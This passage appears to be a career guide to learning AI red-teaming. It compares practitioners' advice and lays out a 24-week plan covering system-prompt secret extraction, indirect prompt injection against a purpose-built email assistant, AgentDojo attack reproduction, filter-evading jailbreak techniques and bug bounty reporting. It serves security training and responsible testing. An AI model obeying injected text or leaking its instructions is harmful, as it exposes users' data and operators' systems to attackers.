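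These practitioners mostly test products that companies have connected to valuable data, and none reports how many findings came from each cause. Their advice fits consulting and product security better than work on a model's refusals, where there may be no excess permissions to find.

The job market gives some support to the security-first argument. SANS checked advertisements in September 2026 and concluded that most AI security work was being added to existing jobs. Of the ten roles in its guide, employers were hiring for four under an AI title, five were established security jobs with new duties, and one had no title yet. SANS benefits from this conclusion because it sells courses to people in those established jobs, but readers can check it by searching for the same advertisements.

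The disagreement hardly affects penetration testers, who already know security and can go straight to studying models. It matters more to newcomers with neither background. Those who want to test products should learn web security first, because without it they may get a model to misbehave but not know whether the result could hurt anyone.

### Building, tools and papers

Most of these practitioners want learners to build something before attacking it. Rehberger thinks taking courses or reading technical books without building anything is a poor use of time. Joe Lucas, in *AI Security Interviews*, adds that practice applications should have different requirements, such as streaming answers or accepting several image formats, because this shows learners what they will encounter as testers. Thacker also suggests, in one sentence, building a simple application. TryHackMe's path has no building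 step, so learners can start sooner but learn less about where developers are likely to take shortcuts.

Practitioners also broadly support **manual work before tools**. Haddix says most of his company's penetration tests are manual, with AI helping on 20% or 30% of the work. Galinkin points out that a process that is difficult by hand is very hard to automate. He tried combinations of models and agents on about 60 small programs, and all of them could find flaws, but they found nothing useful in jq, a real tool for processing data. Newer models than the 2025 ones he used may well succeed, but a learner who has never done the task by hand would struggle to tell whether a tool had failed or the program was sound. Tools still have a place, and Microsoft's red team teaches both manual and automated methods in its course, according to Black Hat.

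Practitioners differ most on when to read research. Rehberger says he would not have understood much of Michael Kissner's paper *Hacking Neural Networks* without taking courses first. Haddix looks through new AI preprints almost every day and has software summarise the ones he needs. He also spends two intensive weeks updating his class each time he teaches it. They probably differ because Haddix reads to keep up with a field he already knows, whereas Rehberger was still learning the vocabulary. A beginner should start with one paper on an attack they have just tried, and read its methods in full, because they can't yet tell when a summary is wrong.

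None of these paths spends much time on measurement. Van Tuyl covers it most, advising testers to log inputs and outputs, retry each attack and record the conditions in which it worked. He doesn't explain how to calculate a success rate from those records, so the plan below gives measurement more time than anything else.

### A plan for a penetration tester

This plan takes 192 hours over 24 weeks, with about six hours of exercises and two of reading each week. It assumes the learner can already test websites and write simple Python.

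| Weeks and hours | Exercises | Reading | Test before moving on | Origin of the exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (24 hours) | Use two models daily. Put a secret in a system prompt and try to extract it. Send one request 50 times at each of two temperatures. | The first two parts of Thacker's guide | Calculate a 95% interval for each success rate and explain why one refusal proves little | Thacker; the repeated requests are a new suggestion |
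| 4–7 (32 hours) | Build an email assistant with invented mail and a test mail server. Then make a deliberately vulnerable copy. | OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications; Greshake and colleagues on indirect injection | Replace the model with a stand-in and show which harmful actions the application allows | Rehberger and Lucas; the stand-in follows from Microsoft's advice |
| 8–12 (40 hours) | Attack the assistant and PortSwigger's labs by hand. Spend the last week on an unfamiliar application. | Thacker's attack scenarios; Haddix's taxonomy | In eight hours, trace a route from untrusted text to a harmful action, or record where each attempt stopped | Thacker, Van Tuyl and Haddix |
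| 13–18 (48 hours) | Reproduce a published result on AgentDojo | *PIPETTE*; Chouldechova and colleagues on comparing success rates | Match the result within the margin of error, or investigate the difference and document the likely cause | New suggestion |
| 19–21 (24 hours) | Write a program that varies an attack first found by hand, then check the judge's decisions | Nasr and colleagues on adaptive attacks | Report how many successes were false and how many techniques the rest used | Galinkin's argument for manual work first; the exercise is a new suggestion |
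| 22–24 (24 hours) | Assess an open-source application on a private machine and write a report | Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's operations | A colleague repeats the main result from the report and its evidence files | Van Tuyl's questions about access; the report is a new suggestion |

The hours, the choice of reading and the tests are also new suggestions, and nobody has tried the plan on a group of learners. The tests matter more than the dates, so a learner who fails one should take another week and shorten the automation stage, which is easiest to finish later at work.

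In weeks 8 to 12, the learner can organise the attacks as Thacker does. He first looks for every source of outside text, then for every way data could leave the application, such as an email or a link, and tries to connect the two. Haddix's taxonomy helps with the wording by separating what the tester wants the model to do from the technique and from the disguise that gets it past a filter. Recording these separately in the log makes it easier to see which part failed.

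The unfamiliar application in week 12 addresses a weakness Haddix sees in the people he mentors. They arrive from training platforms knowing the tools and the types of vulnerability but have never had to work something out without help. Haddix once arrived at a client for an ordinary Wi-Fi test and found a direct wireless link between two bank branches. He had a week on site, so he ordered books overnight and worked out a method as he went. Practice labs can't teach this skill if the learner knows there is a flaw and can look up the solution. An open-source assistant that nobody has prepared as an exercise is better, provided it runs on the learner's own machine with invented data.

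#### Reproducing a published result

AgentDojo suits this stage because it is public, and *PIPETTE* used it to test Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a good gaming computer. The learner should choose one fixed attack on the undefended model, write down the published settings, and run the ordinary tasks before the attack, because the attack result will mean little if the agent can't complete them.

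**Example – A learner gets a different success rate**

Suppose a study reports that an attack succeeded on 46% of 420 pairs of tasks, and the learner measures 41%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.46 × 0.54/420 + 0.41 × 0.59/420) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 6.7 points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. The real margin is probably smaller because both runs used the same tasks. A second run would show how much the learner's own result varies.

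If the learner had measured 30%, they would need to explain the 16-point gap. They might have used a compressed copy of the model, a newer version of AgentDojo or a different temperature. They should change one of these at a time and rerun the test. They should also read 20 transcripts in which the attack failed, since the agent may have crashed or never opened the planted text. This will take most of the 48 hours, and the learner will learn more from it than from an exact match.

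### Adapting the plan to other backgrounds

A machine-learning engineer and someone from psychology or linguistics can use the same stages, with the hours moved to what they lack.

| Stage | Penetration tester | Machine-learning engineer | Psychologist or linguist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing basics | None | 56 hours on web security and access control | 48 hours on Python and the command line |
| Using models | 24 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours |
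| Building an application | 32 hours | 20 hours, mostly on permissions and logs | 24 hours, changing an existing application |
| Attacking by hand | 40 hours | 48 hours | 40 hours, mostly on jailbreaks in several languages |
| Reproducing a result | 48 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours, on a test of harmful answers |
| Automation | 24 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| Final assessment | 24 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
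| Total | 192 hours | 192 hours | 192 hours |

The engineer already knows how to run models and should not spend the extra time on gradient-based attacks. Fifty-six hours of web security study is enough to recognise when a model's mistake crosses a security boundary between two users, though not enough to become a penetration tester.

The training in the third column prepares someone to test for harmful behaviour. Testing a product's security would also require web training, which would take the total beyond 24 weeks. A linguist might make the same request 50 times in each of two languages, have a fluent speaker judge the answers, and compare how often the model refuses. This test uses linguistic knowledge, which Majumdar and colleagues say most employee red-teamers lack.

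The hours spent learning Python are hard to avoid. All 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed about attack datasets had computer science backgrounds, and 14 described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing. The researchers recruited people who publish datasets, so this doesn't show that employers reject linguists. Microsoft's AI Red Team, for example, employs specialists in safety and responsible AI alongside red-teamers, machine-learning researchers and software developers, according to its *Security Researcher* advertisement. But a linguist who can't run a test needs a colleague to find out whether an idea works.

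### Public work that employers can check

TryHackMe claims that employers don't hire the person with the flashiest jailbreak screenshot, but it offers no hiring data, and Trajectory Labs does ask for successful jailbreaks. A screenshot is still weak evidence because it doesn't show the failed attempts. The plan produces work that an employer can examine more closely.

The learner produces a reproducible test in weeks 13 to 18 and publishes the code, settings, logs and an explanation of any difference from the original result. This requires no one's permission, and an interviewer can run the code or ask about the learner's choices. The test is also the clearest evidence of skill in measurement, which a contest ranking doesn't show.

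**A write-up** of the final assessment shows whether the learner can explain a risk. It should follow the format of a finding report and list the attacks that failed. Galinkin is adding numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software flaws, to the results of NVIDIA's scanner garak. A learner can add them to the write-up too, so that a developer who knows little about AI recognises the flaw and the usual fix. If the open-source application has a real vulnerability, the learner should tell its maintainers privately and publish after they have fixed it.

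Rehberger planned his husky project as a series of posts, with one on building and deploying the application and later ones on the threat model and the attacks. This format shows readers how the author thinks and gives a beginner something to publish in the second month.

Learners can also contribute to a public tool such as garak. Galinkin says its maintainers welcome outside code and try to give good feedback on it. A new test is a small piece of work, but experienced people will review it, and that kind of review is otherwise hard to get without a job in the field.

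**An accepted report** to a bug bounty carries the most weight, because a company with no reason to flatter the learner has confirmed that the problem was real. It is also the hardest to plan for, because companies reject so many reports. Thacker recommends stating who is responsible for the fix, since an application's developer can repair its permissions but can't retrain a model rented from someone else. He also advises including screenshots and video, because results vary.

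A learner who wants an accepted report by the end of the plan should start looking in week 13, after passing the test on the unfamiliar application, and set aside extra hours for the search. Companies can take weeks to reply. If no company has accepted a report by week 24, the learner can still apply for jobs with the reproducible test and the write-up.
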